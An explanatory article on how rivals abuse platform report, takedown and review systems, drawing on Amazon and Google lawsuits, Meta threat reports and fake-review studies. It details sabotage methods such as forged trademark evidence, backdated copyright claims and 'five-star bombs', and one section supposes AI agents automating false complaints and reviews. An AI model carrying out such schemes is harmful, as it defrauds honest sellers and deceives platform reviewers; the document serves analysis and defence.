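# How AI agents could turn platform reporting and review systems against competitors

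## How do reporting and review systems work, and how can a rival abuse them?

Marketplaces, video sites, app stores and map services rely on their users to help keep order among the listings, videos, shop profiles and comments that other people post. A *report* (called a flag on many sites) is a user's complaint to a platform that content, an account or a listing breaks its rules. A *review* is a customer's rating of a product or business, usually a number of stars and a few lines of text. Reports influence who stays on the platform and reviews influence who gets seen there, and competitors can submit both. Sellers on Amazon were already using false complaints and fake reviews against one another in 2018, before software could do much of that work on its own.

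### From complaint to penalty

On YouTube, for example, any logged-in user can report a video by picking a reason from a fixed list, such as sexual content or the promotion of terrorism. YouTube hides the identity of the *complainant* (whoever files the report, honest or not, human or automated) from other users. YouTube says its reviewers check the video against all of the site's rules, whatever reason the complainant chose. A rival who suspects a competitor of breaking some rule therefore does not need to guess which one.

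Software then sorts the queue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks content for human review by how much harm it could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, software also routes each case to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Meta lets its technology settle the cases it can analyse alone, so some reports never reach a person. YouTube's software looks for suspicious or exceptionally high volumes of flags to guard against *mass reporting*, the filing of many coordinated or automated reports against one target to get it removed.

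A *verifier*, either a person or a model, then checks whether the report is true before a penalty follows. YouTube has trained people review the videos that users report, and it lets software act alone mainly on spam and on copies of videos that reviewers have already judged. It tells users that if reviewers find no violation, "no amount of reporting will change that."

Whether that holds depends on how often the platform checks the same video. Suppose a verifier wrongly condemns an innocent video once in every hundred checks. If a hundred reports set off a hundred independent checks, the chance of at least one wrong verdict would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure would be lower because real checks of the same video are not independent, and whatever misled one reviewer will tend to mislead the next. Repeated checks still add risk, so it matters a good deal that the software described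 in Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) let reviewers deal with identical reports together.

YouTube gives a channel a warning for its first violation and a strike for the next. One strike stops new posts for a week and a second stops them for two weeks. Three strikes within 90 days end the channel and remove all its videos. The creator can appeal, unless YouTube removed the video on privacy grounds, and a person reviews the case again and makes a final decision. But the penalty applies before the appeal, so a business that suffers a *wrongful removal* (a penalty on a target that broke no rule) loses sales or viewers while it waits, even if it wins.

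Complaints that rest on a legal claim, such as copyright or trademark infringement, go through a separate process. The law pushes the platform to act on such a *legal notice*, so the platform has less freedom to ignore it. YouTube has separate forms for these claims and warns that complainants who abuse them may lose their Google accounts. Amazon has gone much further for counterfeits. Before 2019, a brand had to report a suspected counterfeit and wait while Amazon investigated. Under Amazon's *Project Zero*, an enrolled brand can remove the listing itself immediately, without Amazon checking the claim first, and the affected sellers receive a notice of complaint.

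Amazon relies instead on the brand's record. It considers what share of the brand's past infringement reports it accepted, requires training, and withdraws access from brands whose accuracy falls below 99%. This is a strict version of *reporter reputation*, a score based on the outcomes of a complainant's past reports that determines how much weight a new report gets.

### From review to search rank

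Software screens reviews before shoppers see them. A *fake review* is one, positive or negative, that does not reflect a real customer's experience. Amazon analyses thousands of data points across billions of reviews before publication, and in 2025 it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fakes. That figure does not measure how many fakes got through or how many honest customers' reviews were blocked.

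The reviews that pass count toward the star rating. Amazon calculates this rating with models that consider how recent a review is and whether its writer bought the product, rather than taking a simple average. An Amazon moderator, quoting the company's help page to sellers, said that a rating without a confirmed purchase does not count until the customer adds text, an image or a video. A *verified review* is one that the platform has tied to a confirmed purchase or visit. The platform confirms only the transaction, so a competitor who buys the product and then lies about it can still leave a verified review.

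A lower rating also lowers a product's search rank, largely through its effect on shoppers. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a paper for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites surveys in which reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers. Fewer stars should mean fewer purchases per visit, and Amazon's search ranking responds to that ratio. Schneier (2018), in *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace*, quotes a report of sellers who bought misleading Google ads for a competitor's product, such as a dog food ad that led to a shampoo. Visitors clicked but did not buy, and Amazon's software moved the product down in the search results. A lower-ranked product gets fewer buyers, and so fewer of the honest reviews that might raise its rating.

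A business can also lose its account over ratings of the seller rather than the product. PPC Land, a news site on online advertising, describes Amazon's Order Defect Rate, which combines negative feedback, refund claims under Amazon's guarantee and card chargebacks. Sellers above 1% risk losing the right to sell. Three bad orders would put a shop above that threshold if it had 200 orders in the period Amazon counts.

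### Why platforms need strangers

The obvious reason platforms rely on user reports is the volume of activity. YouTube received over 30 million human flags on videos in the last three months of 2017. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a study of moderation on Wikipedia, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) observe that human moderators often cannot review everything, so communities let a wider group of users point them to likely trouble. They also note that disgruntled users can coordinate their flags to overwhelm moderators and target opponents.

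Software has since taken over much of the searching. Amazon says that in 2024 it blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them. Scanning handles the remaining cases badly because the deciding fact is not on the page. For example, only the buyer knows that a charger overheated or that a box held a used item, and only the rights holder knows whether it licensed a photograph. Platforms therefore rely most on outsiders' reports in the cases where those reports are hardest to check.

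People who report content often have only a vague idea of what happens next. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 social media users who had recently flagged something, most of them from marginalised groups. They wanted platforms to offer flagging, and often saw it as a shared duty to keep online spaces clean. But they had large gaps in their understanding of how platforms evaluate flags, and they worried about the effort involved and about their privacy. Because the sample was small and drawn mostly from marginalised groups, the study is better evidence of what kinds of confusion exist than of how common each one is.

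*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) tested remedies in a larger experiment, in which 2,936 Americans reported a post through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Respondents found the process more transparent when the form displayed the platform's rules, and felt they had more of a say when it included a text box. They also asked for protection against people who flag acceptable content to get it removed.

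Shim and Jhaver list political objection, organised campaigns and personal vendettas among the known motives for flagging. Zhang and colleagues cite players who reported teammates they blamed for losing a game, and fans of Chinese celebrities who publicly organised mass reporting of critical posts. Unlike these people, a business rival stands to make money from reporting.

### Three attacks on a rival

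The simplest attack is a fake negative review. One dishonest customer rarely matters, so an attacker may use a *Sybil attack*, in which one actor runs many accounts to pose as many people. Some fake reviews work without large numbers because they target the platform's enforcement staff instead of shoppers. *Prime and Punishment*, Josh Dzieza's December 2018 investigation for the technology news site The Verge, describes sabotage among Amazon sellers. Amazon became stricter about safety after hoverboards began exploding in 2016, and it was quick to suspend sellers over safety claims. According to a summary in Longreads (2019), sellers responded by buying each other's products, setting them on fire and posting the photographs as reviews.

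A rival can also send the platform a false report or a false legal notice. Dzieza describes a seller named Harris who had trademarked his survival watch and registered its brand with Amazon, but had not trademarked the name of his seller account. Someone else trademarked it, using evidence that included a photograph from Harris's own listing that showed his hands. The impostor then used the trademark to enroll in Amazon's brand registry, a programme that gives trademark owners quick ways to take down infringing sellers, and gained the power to remove Harris from his own listings. The registration was genuine, so checking it would not have exposed the fraud. The deception was in the application to the patent office, which Amazon had no reason to examine.

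The third attack uses fake praise. Platforms punish sellers who buy good reviews, so an attacker posts obviously fake five-star reviews on a rival's product and waits for the platform to conclude that the rival bought them. Dzieza opens with the case of a seller named Plansky, the target of what Longreads calls a "five-star bomb". Amazon's crackdown on bought reviews had made this attack possible.

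Planting fake praise for a competitor works because platforms infer that the business that gains from fake reviews paid for them, and they are usually right. The attacker doesn't need to hide the fakes. Better detection weakens a campaign of false one-star reviews but makes this attack more reliable, unless the platform deletes the fakes without blaming the seller or can tell who ordered them. Harsher penalties also help the attacker. Osborne wants regulators to make platforms punish those involved in review fraud more severely, with bans, suspensions and lower search placement. There are good reasons for that, but a competitor can try to bring each added penalty down on an innocent seller. Dzieza's article, in a passage that New Savanna (2018) reproduces, describes Amazon's rules as "the ultimate weapon in the constant warfare of Marketplace."

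An appeal does not always help a wrongly suspended seller. Longreads reports that Amazon often reinstated suspended sellers only if they admitted guilt, so innocent sellers had to confess falsely or stay suspended. Fake positive reviews planted by a rival may also harm a seller even if the platform never notices them. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) covers George Mason University research that found businesses using fake positive reviews can lose consumers' trust. Shoppers who spot the fakes have no way of knowing that a rival wrote them.

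Dzieza's cases are individual sellers' stories, so they show that these methods exist but not how common they are. More recent accounts can be harder to interpret. In mid-2026 an anonymous British seller blamed a competitor's one-star ratings and counterfeit complaints for the suspension of an Amazon account, but PPC Land reports that Amazon's representative said the cause might have been a missing authorisation from the brand.

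### When harming a rival pays

Sabotage yields nothing by itself. The attacker profits only if the rival's lost customers come over, and that depends on how many other sellers are waiting to receive them. Suppose the rival loses *L* sales, a fraction *d* of them moves to the attacker, and the attacker earns a profit *m* on each. The attack costs *c* to carry out, and with probability *p* the platform or a court catches the attacker, who then loses *F*. Attacking pays when

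*d* × *m* × *L* > *c* + *p* × *F*.

If a rival loses 1,000 sales, each worth $5 in profit, an attacker who wins half of those buyers gains $2,500. If there are twenty similar sellers and the attacker wins only a twentieth of the buyers, the gain is $250, and the other sellers get the rest without taking any risk. Fake praise for the attacker's own product doesn't share the benefit with other sellers in this way, which is a reason to expect it to be more common than attacks on rivals in crowded markets.

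Sabotage makes the most sense when sellers compete for a few places. The first page of search results has a fixed number of places, and when one product drops, those below it move up. Longreads describes sellers who sabotage the listing directly above their own. The incentive is even stronger when several merchants sell the same item and compete for what sellers call the buy box, where Amazon makes one merchant the default choice for buyers, so *d* can approach 1.

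### What an AI agent could take over

An *AI agent* is software built on a language model that plans and carries out actions, such as browsing and filling in forms, with little human direction. Older bots followed a fixed script and tended to send identical reports, which are easy to group. An agent could read a platform's rules, search a rival's listings for anything resembling a violation, write a specific complaint, submit it, follow the case and answer the platform's questions. It could also write reviews. In the inequality above, an agent lowers *c*, and it may also lower *p* if no employee has to know about the scheme.

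AI agents help with some of these attacks more than others. They help least with planted praise, since crude fakes are good enough and people could already produce them cheaply. They help more with reports and legal notices, because much of the work is reading, writing and paperwork. Zhang's interviewees complained of this burden, which has presumably deterred some liars along with some honest users. A person takes several minutes to fill in a text box like the one Shim and Jhaver's respondents appreciated, and an agent takes a few seconds. But somebody still has to pay for the goods an agent orders, and a trademark office still charges a fee and takes time.

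Honest parties can use the same software. A brand may set an agent to search for counterfeits and report each one it finds, and a platform may use a model as its verifier. A burst of well-written complaints from one source may therefore come from a saboteur, or from a trademark owner using an agent to deal with a real counterfeiting problem. Amazon's terms for sellers have included an Agent Policy since March 4, 2026, according to PPC Land.

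## Do false reports get accounts and listings removed?

False reports do get accounts and listings removed. Google and Amazon have told American courts that they took down sellers' pages or product images because competitors sent false legal notices, and some of the notices that fooled Google were very careless. The evidence on ordinary user reports is weaker. In all the cases below, people filed the complaints, either by hand or with simple scripts.

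Proving that a false report worked requires showing that the target broke no rule, that the complainant lied, and that the platform acted because of the complaint. A successful appeal shows that the target broke no rule, and a boast by the attacker may reveal the lie. But usually only the platform's staff can tell whether the complaint caused the removal, and they seldom discuss it in public.

### Campaigns against political critics

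The best-documented campaign of ordinary reports came from Vietnam. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, announced that Meta had removed a network that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. Its members worked mostly from their real accounts or duplicates of them, and filed hundreds or sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets. Many also kept fake accounts that they renamed to resemble a target, then reported the target's real account as the impostor.

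By inventing an impersonator, the operators created the evidence that a careful reviewer would look for, which a large volume of reports cannot do. A reviewer who investigates such a complaint finds two accounts in one person's name and has to work out which is genuine. False complainants elsewhere have created evidence in the same way with websites and trademarks.

Meta (2022) described a similar network in Russia, which repeatedly accused people in Ukraine and Russia of violations they had not committed. Meta removed both networks. It has therefore confirmed that organised groups file false reports in bulk, but it did not say how many targets lost accounts or posts. The Vietnamese government said the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

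### Takedowns for sale

Other groups report people for money. In *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril followed two of them in the winter of 2020–21. One was made up of a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia judging by their Arabic, who used scripts to report an Instagram user hundreds of times from several accounts. Facebook, now Meta, would suspend the user after several such reports. A 16-year-old member said he then convinced Facebook that the account was his, took control of it and sold it for $20 to $50.

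These teenagers sold the stolen account itself, so unlike a rival seller, they did not need to win over the victim's customers. At $20 to $50 per account, the attacks are profitable only if each one costs almost nothing, which explains why the teenagers used scripts.

One of their targets was a Dutch teenager with over 20,000 followers. People had reported her five or six times in two years, and she had always recovered her account. Kayser-Bril contacted her after her username appeared in the group's chat, and her account was gone two days after they spoke. The timing suggests that the group was responsible, but nobody outside Facebook can rule out another cause. The company declined to answer detailed questions on the record and said only that it had invested in technology to detect coordinated or automated reporting.

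The second group worked from Pakistan and sold a mass-reporting tool for $10. Its lists named about 400 targets in forty countries, including members of the Ahmadiyya religious movement, separatists, atheists, journalists and feminists. An atheist in Belfast on one of the lists said "hundreds" of his posts had been blocked over seven years. He could not say whether this group was responsible, because Facebook told people nothing about the reports against them. Another target, Trista Hendren, who publishes feminist books in Norway, said Facebook's official procedures never led to any action. She got posts and accounts back only through personal contacts at the company.

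In the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (2021), even people who wrote or used scripts to report TikTok videos disagreed about whether they worked. A 14-year-old in Denmark said his script only sped up the removal of videos that broke the rules. A Saudi programmer thought a false campaign might at most block someone from posting for a few minutes. A Hungarian teenager who had used such tools said they could take down almost anything that wasn't hugely popular. A programmer from Kurdistan, who sold his script for $50, said it had removed videos that broke no rules until TikTok fixed the bug it relied on.

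TikTok denied that mass reporting led to automatic removal or made removal more likely, and said that people review reported posts. That denial and the Kurdish programmer's story could both be true, because TikTok may have fixed a flaw in its system before describing it. Two academics the newspaper consulted thought the tools might have worked when new, or might work with a lot of manual effort.

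The newspaper's strongest case of harm is Allen Polyakov, a gamer whose Fortnite videos TikTok removed for supposed nudity or sexual activity. Strangers joined his live streams to boast that they had reported him. He won most of his appeals, but each took 48 to 72 hours, and the trend a video depended on might have passed by then. The successful appeals show that TikTok removed videos that broke no rule, and the boasts suggest that somebody was reporting him falsely. However, TikTok also let software moderate some categories of content, so a faulty classifier could have caused the removals on its own. False reporting is therefore only suspected in his case, and most creators who complain of mass reporting have less evidence.

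### Why one copyright notice can be enough

A single copyright complaint can be enough to get material removed. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, protects companies from liability for material that their users post. To keep that protection, a company must, among other things, promptly remove whatever a complete notice identifies. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the material said to infringe it, and include a signature and contact details. The complainant must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and, under penalty of perjury, that they are acting for the owner.

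Platform staff can easily check that all of these items are present, but checking whether they are true is much harder, partly because many copyrights aren't listed in any register. A federal court in Massachusetts also ruled that a complainant's belief does not have to be reasonable, according to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026). The losing side plans to appeal.

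A network of Twitter accounts friendly to Tanzania's government used false copyright notices against activists. Its operators copied the activists' tweets onto a website, backdated the copies to look like the originals, and accused the activists of copying. Twitter took the tweets down and, in two cases, suspended the activist's account. The network's accounts averaged nine followers, and 166 had none. Once Twitter learned of the scheme, it restored the activists' accounts and referred the network to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. The researchers found the true dates in the website's own records, so a modest check would have exposed the forgery before Twitter acted. They did not establish who ran the network, but Twitter's reversal of the removals confirms that they happened.

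False copyright notices can still get content removed. In April 2026 one briefly took down a news story about a search-optimisation firm, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026). *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* (Trendacosta, 2026) calls copyright claims a shortcut for removing any content, whether it is true, parody or opinion.

### Google and the T-shirt shops

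The largest documented attack on business rivals used the same kind of notice. In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam, alleging that they had opened at least 65 accounts and filed thousands of false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses (Google, 2023). Many of the addresses belonged to online shops selling printed T-shirts. The men appeared to be connected with their own T-shirt sites, and Google accused them of trying to remove competitors from its search results. It suspected that notices against another half a million addresses were also false.

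The notices were crude. The men claimed to act for Amazon, Taylor Swift and several sports teams, and they used Elon Musk's name to object to a shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician". Where the form asked for a company, they sometimes typed "TESTTT" or "this is funny game." Google conceded in its complaint that its system had nonetheless removed "a significant number" of the targeted web addresses for a time. A later paragraph implies that it delisted all 117,000, so the exact total is uncertain.

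The worst-hit business was a Google customer that spent tens of millions of dollars a year on search advertising. Between August and December 2022, the men targeted more than 35,000 of its web addresses. Its traffic dropped during the holiday season, and Google estimated that the company and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue before Google reinstated everything. That is roughly $140 per address. Google estimated its own loss at $2 million to $3 million.

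Google could overlook an attack of this size because it receives requests against more than 600 million addresses a year. If the men had sent all of their 117,000 in a single year, those would have made up about one in 5,000 of the total. The attack stands out only if someone counts the complaints against each shop or groups the accounts that sent them.

The defendants in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, never appeared in court. In September 2024 a judge granted Google a default judgment, meaning a win against a party who does not respond. The order permanently bars the men from filing false notices, opening Google accounts or using Google's products to harm others. Nobody tested Google's evidence in court about who the men were or what they wanted. Google's admission that it removed the pages is more trustworthy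 because it reflects badly on the company.

The penalty would deter few people. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, Google asked for no money, and the order is unlikely to have much effect on other scammers. A ban on opening new accounts is a weak deterrent for an attacker abroad. Google did not estimate what the men earned, so the case shows serious damage to competitors but not whether the attack was profitable.

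### False infringement claims on Amazon

In its *Complaint for Damages and Equitable Relief* (2023), Amazon described a faster attack, accusing an account called Sidesk of filing 3,850 takedown requests in nine days, from 19 to 27 December 2021. Sidesk had used a US trademark application to join Amazon's brand registry. Amazon approved the account, deactivated it a week later, received a second registry application the same day and approved that one on 19 December. The trademark office had terminated Sidesk's trademark application nine days earlier, so checking its status would have been enough to refuse the account.

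Sidesk's evidence consisted of websites filled with pictures copied from other sellers' Amazon listings. Sidesk presented the copies as its own originals and accused the sellers of infringing them. One of the sites was three days old when Sidesk cited it.

Amazon wrote that the scheme succeeded "in limited circumstances", but it also counted 495 product listings that Sidesk had falsely accused and said it removed content from 403 of them. If those 495 are all the listings Sidesk named, about four in five lost content. Often Amazon removed product images rather than the whole listing, and it later restored the images and blocked Sidesk's account. As with Google, the admission that it removed content is the firmest part of the complaint. The claims about Sidesk's intentions are allegations, and Amazon did not know who was behind the account when it sued.

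Sidesk's volume of takedown requests was unusually high. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Sues Sellers for Abusing Their Takedown Request System* reports that two other accounts Amazon sued allegedly filed 229 and 59 requests over a few months.

Amazon's later suits target the supply of bad trademarks. The trademark office had found that the company behind Sidesk's application had filed more than 15,800 applications with false information, and the office terminated them all. Amazon says other sellers have used invalid trademarks to enter its registry and file false notices against honest sellers of the same products, in order to divert sales to themselves. As with the buy box, rivals who sell the same item have the most to gain from sabotage.

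In one of these suits, filed in 2024, Amazon accuses a lawyer of letting a Chinese company use his credentials to file thousands of inaccurate trademark registrations. A judge refused to dismiss the suit in March 2026, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Inc et al v. Morton et al*. The ruling lets the case go forward but does not settle whether Amazon's account is true. A second suit, described in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Accuses Attorney, Chinese Trademark Companies of Fraud* (2025), concerns thousands of allegedly fraudulent registrations and takedown notices. The accused lawyer was still trying to have that suit dismissed in February 2026, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Inc et al v. Hao et al*.

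Sellers have also gone to court. Benson Mills, a company that sells on Amazon, sued a man who had told Amazon that the company was infringing copyrights that it owned itself. He did not appear, and in *Benson Mills Inc. v. Fortenberry* (2024) the US District Court for the Western District of Washington granted a default judgment and ordered him to stop.

### Harder cases from 2025 and 2026

A complaint can rest on a real right and still be abusive. The blog post *wrongfully claiming Amazon ASIN might be false advertising* (2025) analyses a dispute over Amazon listings (an ASIN is Amazon's catalogue number for a product). A company, Tag-Z, held German trademarks for names including "P-38" and "P-51". It allegedly used them, without needing to forge anything, to join Amazon's brand registry and block sales in the United States. Amazon told a competitor, Best Glide, that product pages it had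 treated as generic now had Tag-Z as their brand owner, and Best Glide says its sales fell markedly. The court has let Best Glide's claim proceed.

Patents raise a similar problem because an officially granted patent can still be legally invalid. In March 2026 a federal court in Washington barred an individual from sending Amazon complaints based on a design patent for a toy robotic vehicle. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), the judge found serious questions about the patent's validity, which is a lower bar than finding that the complaints were dishonest. Two Shenzhen companies allege in a *Complaint* (2025) to a federal court in Illinois that a rival seller of puzzle boards falsely accused them of patent infringement to suppress competition and keep prices up.

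In a lawsuit reported in November 2026, The Everything Editions, a Miami publisher of dog-breed photo books, alleges that a competitor in the city paid someone to get its accounts banned. The contractor allegedly filed copyright notices on Meta's platforms in The Everything Editions' own name. Meta says it closes the accounts of repeat infringers "when appropriate", so a few false notices can threaten a whole account. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the contractor later offered to withdraw the notices and identify his client if The Everything Editions took its pages offline for 30 hours, so that he could collect his fee.

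If the account is accurate, the contractor was willing to cheat the client, who could see that the pages had disappeared but not why. He was also willing to expose the client, so hiring him made the client more likely to get caught.

### How common are false reports?

Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, analysed 10 million reports from 2012 and 2013 on Yahoo Answers, a site where users answered one another's questions. Human inspectors checked reported posts before deleting them. The number of reports each user filed correlated with the number the inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for reports on questions and 0.92 for reports on answers. The researchers concluded that users generally did not exploit the reporting system, and that a reported post was very likely to break the rules.

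The correlation does not establish that second claim, because it measures how steadily upheld reports rise with filed reports, not what proportion the inspectors upheld. If they had upheld exactly one report in ten from every user, the correlation would have been 1. The figures are evidence against one kind of abuse, since the correlation would have been lower if inspectors had rejected nearly all the reports from many of the most active complainants. This is mildly encouraging, because Yahoo imposed no penalty for false reports and no limit on their number.

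The study also relied only on the inspectors' verdicts to decide whether reports were true, so any false report that deceived an inspector counted as valid. Yahoo Answers users had little to gain by removing someone else's answer, while a merchant may gain a great deal by removing a competitor's listing in December. The study is therefore little guide to how often businesses file false reports today.

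No one outside the platforms has a better figure. Even a published rate of upheld reports would not show how often false reports succeed, because platforms may uphold false reports and reject honest ones from users who misunderstood the rules. Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar of content moderation at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that platforms often treat the way they apply their rules as proprietary. Targets often never learn that anyone reported them.

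The cases that come to light are probably a poor sample of false reports. Investigators caught people who typed nonsense into forms or cited a website created three days earlier, and a careful saboteur who files a single plausible complaint would leave much less evidence. Legal notices are also overrepresented. Under the DMCA, a platform can recover its losses from a dishonest complainant only if it was harmed by relying on the false notice when it removed something, so Google and Amazon had to admit in court that they had taken material down. TikTok and Meta have had no comparable reason to disclose what ordinary false reports have led to on their platforms.

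## How does the trade in fake reviews work?

Most of the people behind the false legal notices in the court cases seem to have sent the notices themselves. A business that wants fake reviews can buy them, either from strangers it recruits or from a *broker*, a middleman who takes the order and finds people to post. Osborne describes a market that operates openly, where sellers look for reviewers on Facebook and specialised websites take orders and direct individuals or bots to fill them. Foran (2026), in *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews*, reports that review rings abroad also offer negative reviews to businesses that want to hurt a competitor. But the best evidence on prices and effects comes from five-star reviews that businesses bought for themselves.

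The trade is large. *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, a policy paper from the UK consumer organisation Which?, cites British government research that found 11–15% of reviews on widely used shopping sites were fake in the popular product categories it assessed. The share across all products may be different.

### Free goods for five stars

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) observed the market directly for *The Market for Fake Reviews*, a working paper whose final version appeared in the journal *Marketing Science* in 2022. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, picked posts roughly at random, and identified the product behind each one. They found about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked each product's reviews, price, search position and sales rank (Amazon's ordering of products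 by sales, where 1 is the best seller).

On an average day in 2020 they counted about 23 such groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. That makes about 13,000 requests a day, though the number of distinct requests is lower because the same sellers posted in several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

Sellers and reviewers could deal directly, without a broker. A reviewer bought the product on Amazon at the normal price and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the money through PayPal. Sellers of about 15% of the products also offered cash, $6.24 on average and never more than $15. Most reviewers therefore received only the free product, such as a humidifier or phone charger. They also risked not getting the refund, because they paid first and relied on a seller who was already breaking Amazon's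 rules.

Because the reviewer had actually bought the product, Amazon marked the review as verified. The label was almost useless for spotting this trade, since it appeared on 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted from these products and 96% of those it left up.

Sellers mostly bought reviews for products that were already established and well rated. Half of the products had been on Amazon for more than five months, and sellers began recruiting reviewers in the first week for only 17 of the 1,500. The products' average rating was 4.4 stars, slightly above the 4.2 of competing products, though earlier campaigns that the researchers missed may have raised it. Sales had typically been falling for several weeks before the recruiting began. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands.

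### What one review costs

Sherry He and colleagues calculate how many extra sales a fake review must bring in to pay for itself. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the reviewer pays about $26.64 with sales tax. Amazon keeps an 8% commission of $2 and passes $23 to the seller, who then spends about $27.37 on refunding the price and tax and covering PayPal's fee. The seller loses $4.37 in cash plus the $15 product, or about $19.37 in total. Each extra sale to a real customer earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales, or 3.2 if the seller also gives the reviewer the average cash payment.

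In general, let *g* be the share of the price left after making the product, *t* the sales tax rate, *f* PayPal's fee and *a* Amazon's commission, all as fractions of the price. If the seller pays no cash on top, the number of extra sales needed is

(1 − *g* + *t* + *f* + *a*) / (*g* − *a*).

The price cancels out, and the margin *g* matters most. If the $25 product costs $20 to make instead of $15, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales instead of 2.4. Of two products at the same price, the one that costs less to make, and so is probably worse, gains more easily from fake reviews. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, but it also shows why sabotage costs more than self-promotion on Amazon. A seller who buys a rival's product to review it pays the full price and gets none of it back.

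Amazon collects its usual commission on these purchases. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fake reviews stay up, according to Osborne, but it has made no finding against the company. Amazon also has a reason to remove them, since shoppers who stop trusting the ratings may shop elsewhere.

### What the buyer gets

In the weeks after recruiting began, a product's weekly reviews roughly doubled. Its average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then began to fall after about two weeks. The product also climbed in Amazon's search results and stayed higher for at least a month.

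Estimated sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20, but that increase includes the paid reviewers' own orders. These products had been getting just under six reviews a week, so doubling that would mean nearly six more orders from reviewers, enough to account for all four extra sales. The comparison is rough because the two averages do not cover exactly the same products, but it is still a reason not to treat the rise in sales as a measure of new customers.

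Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising around the same time, which makes the effect of the reviews harder to isolate. But in mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers lost most of the boost they were paying for. To help isolate the effect, He et al. compared 74 of these sellers' products with products whose campaigns began at other times, matched on features such as age and ratings. The affected products' sales rank number rose by about 22%, meaning their rank got worse, while the other products' number fell by about 16%.

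Together these changes leave the successful buyers with a rank number about 31% lower than if their ranks had moved like the unlucky group's. The paper's figure is 45.5%, which is how much higher the unlucky group's number was. This comparison also better accounts for the reviewers' own orders, because the unlucky sellers' recruits had presumably bought the product too.

The unlucky group is small, and the purge coincided with the first American lockdowns, when shopping habits changed suddenly. But the gap between the groups disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with an imaginary purge four weeks earlier or four weeks later. The later date also fell during lockdown, so the pandemic alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The study gives good evidence that fake reviews raise sales, but whether a typical campaign makes a profit is less clear, because the researchers did not measure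 how many extra sales each review brought in.

Amazon acted too slowly to take away the benefit. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but half of the deletions came more than 53 days after posting, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. The researchers did not see Amazon remove many of the products, ban many of the sellers or push the products down its search results.

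If Amazon mostly deleted the fake reviews and left the product alone, an attacker who planted praise on a competitor's product, as in a "five-star bomb", would have paid to give the competitor more reviews and a better search position. However, sellers in the Facebook groups wanted realistic reviews, and Amazon may treat crude ones more harshly. Josh Dzieza's 2018 interviews with sellers show that the attack can work, but the Facebook sample suggests that it could often have failed in 2019 and 2020.

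Sellers who buy fake praise for their own products also harm competitors. Osborne argues that honest sellers have no real recourse when a competitor buys reviews, which tempts them to buy some too. Places near the top of the search results are limited, so each seller may feel forced to buy reviews because the others do. If they all buy reviews, they have all spent money and may rank roughly where they started.

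### AI text, human posters

In September 2026 Singapore's competition commission announced its largest fake review investigation to date. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), one man had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, starting in 2023 or earlier. His clients included funeral homes, security firms, hair studios and restaurants. They paid S$139 to S$219 for a package, with the promise that they would overtake their competitors.

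AsiaOne does not give the number of reviews in a package, so the price of a single review is unknown. If each client bought one package, the operator took in between S$13,900 and S$21,900, and repeat orders would have raised that. A small business could easily afford the service.

The operator used generative AI to write the reviews, vary their style, and add local details and small imperfections. Clients could edit the text before it went up. He later built an online dashboard that generated new reviews from a client's existing four- and five-star Google reviews. It also tracked each order and gave the client links to screenshots of the posted reviews.

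But the operator still paid people to post them. He recruited them through Telegram, a messaging app, and supplied the text and rating. AsiaOne does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a review needs an account behind it, and platforms are suspicious of new accounts. Which? found brokers using old accounts with a genuine past, and others selling reviews from accounts with a special status on Google or Yelp, a review site for local businesses. Established accounts take time to build, even though a language model can write the reviews almost for free.

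Buyers of fake reviews used to pay partly for the writing. Foodbeast's *1 In 5 Yelp Reviews Are Fake* describes an investigation by New York's attorney general that ended in 2013, when 19 companies agreed to stop creating fake reviews and to pay more than $350,000 in total. Many of the companies had paid freelance writers in the Philippines, Bangladesh and Eastern Europe $1 to $10 a review. AI can write the reviews instead, but the broker still has to find someone with an account to post them. AI saves even less money on Amazon, where the seller's main expense is the product that the reviewer keeps.

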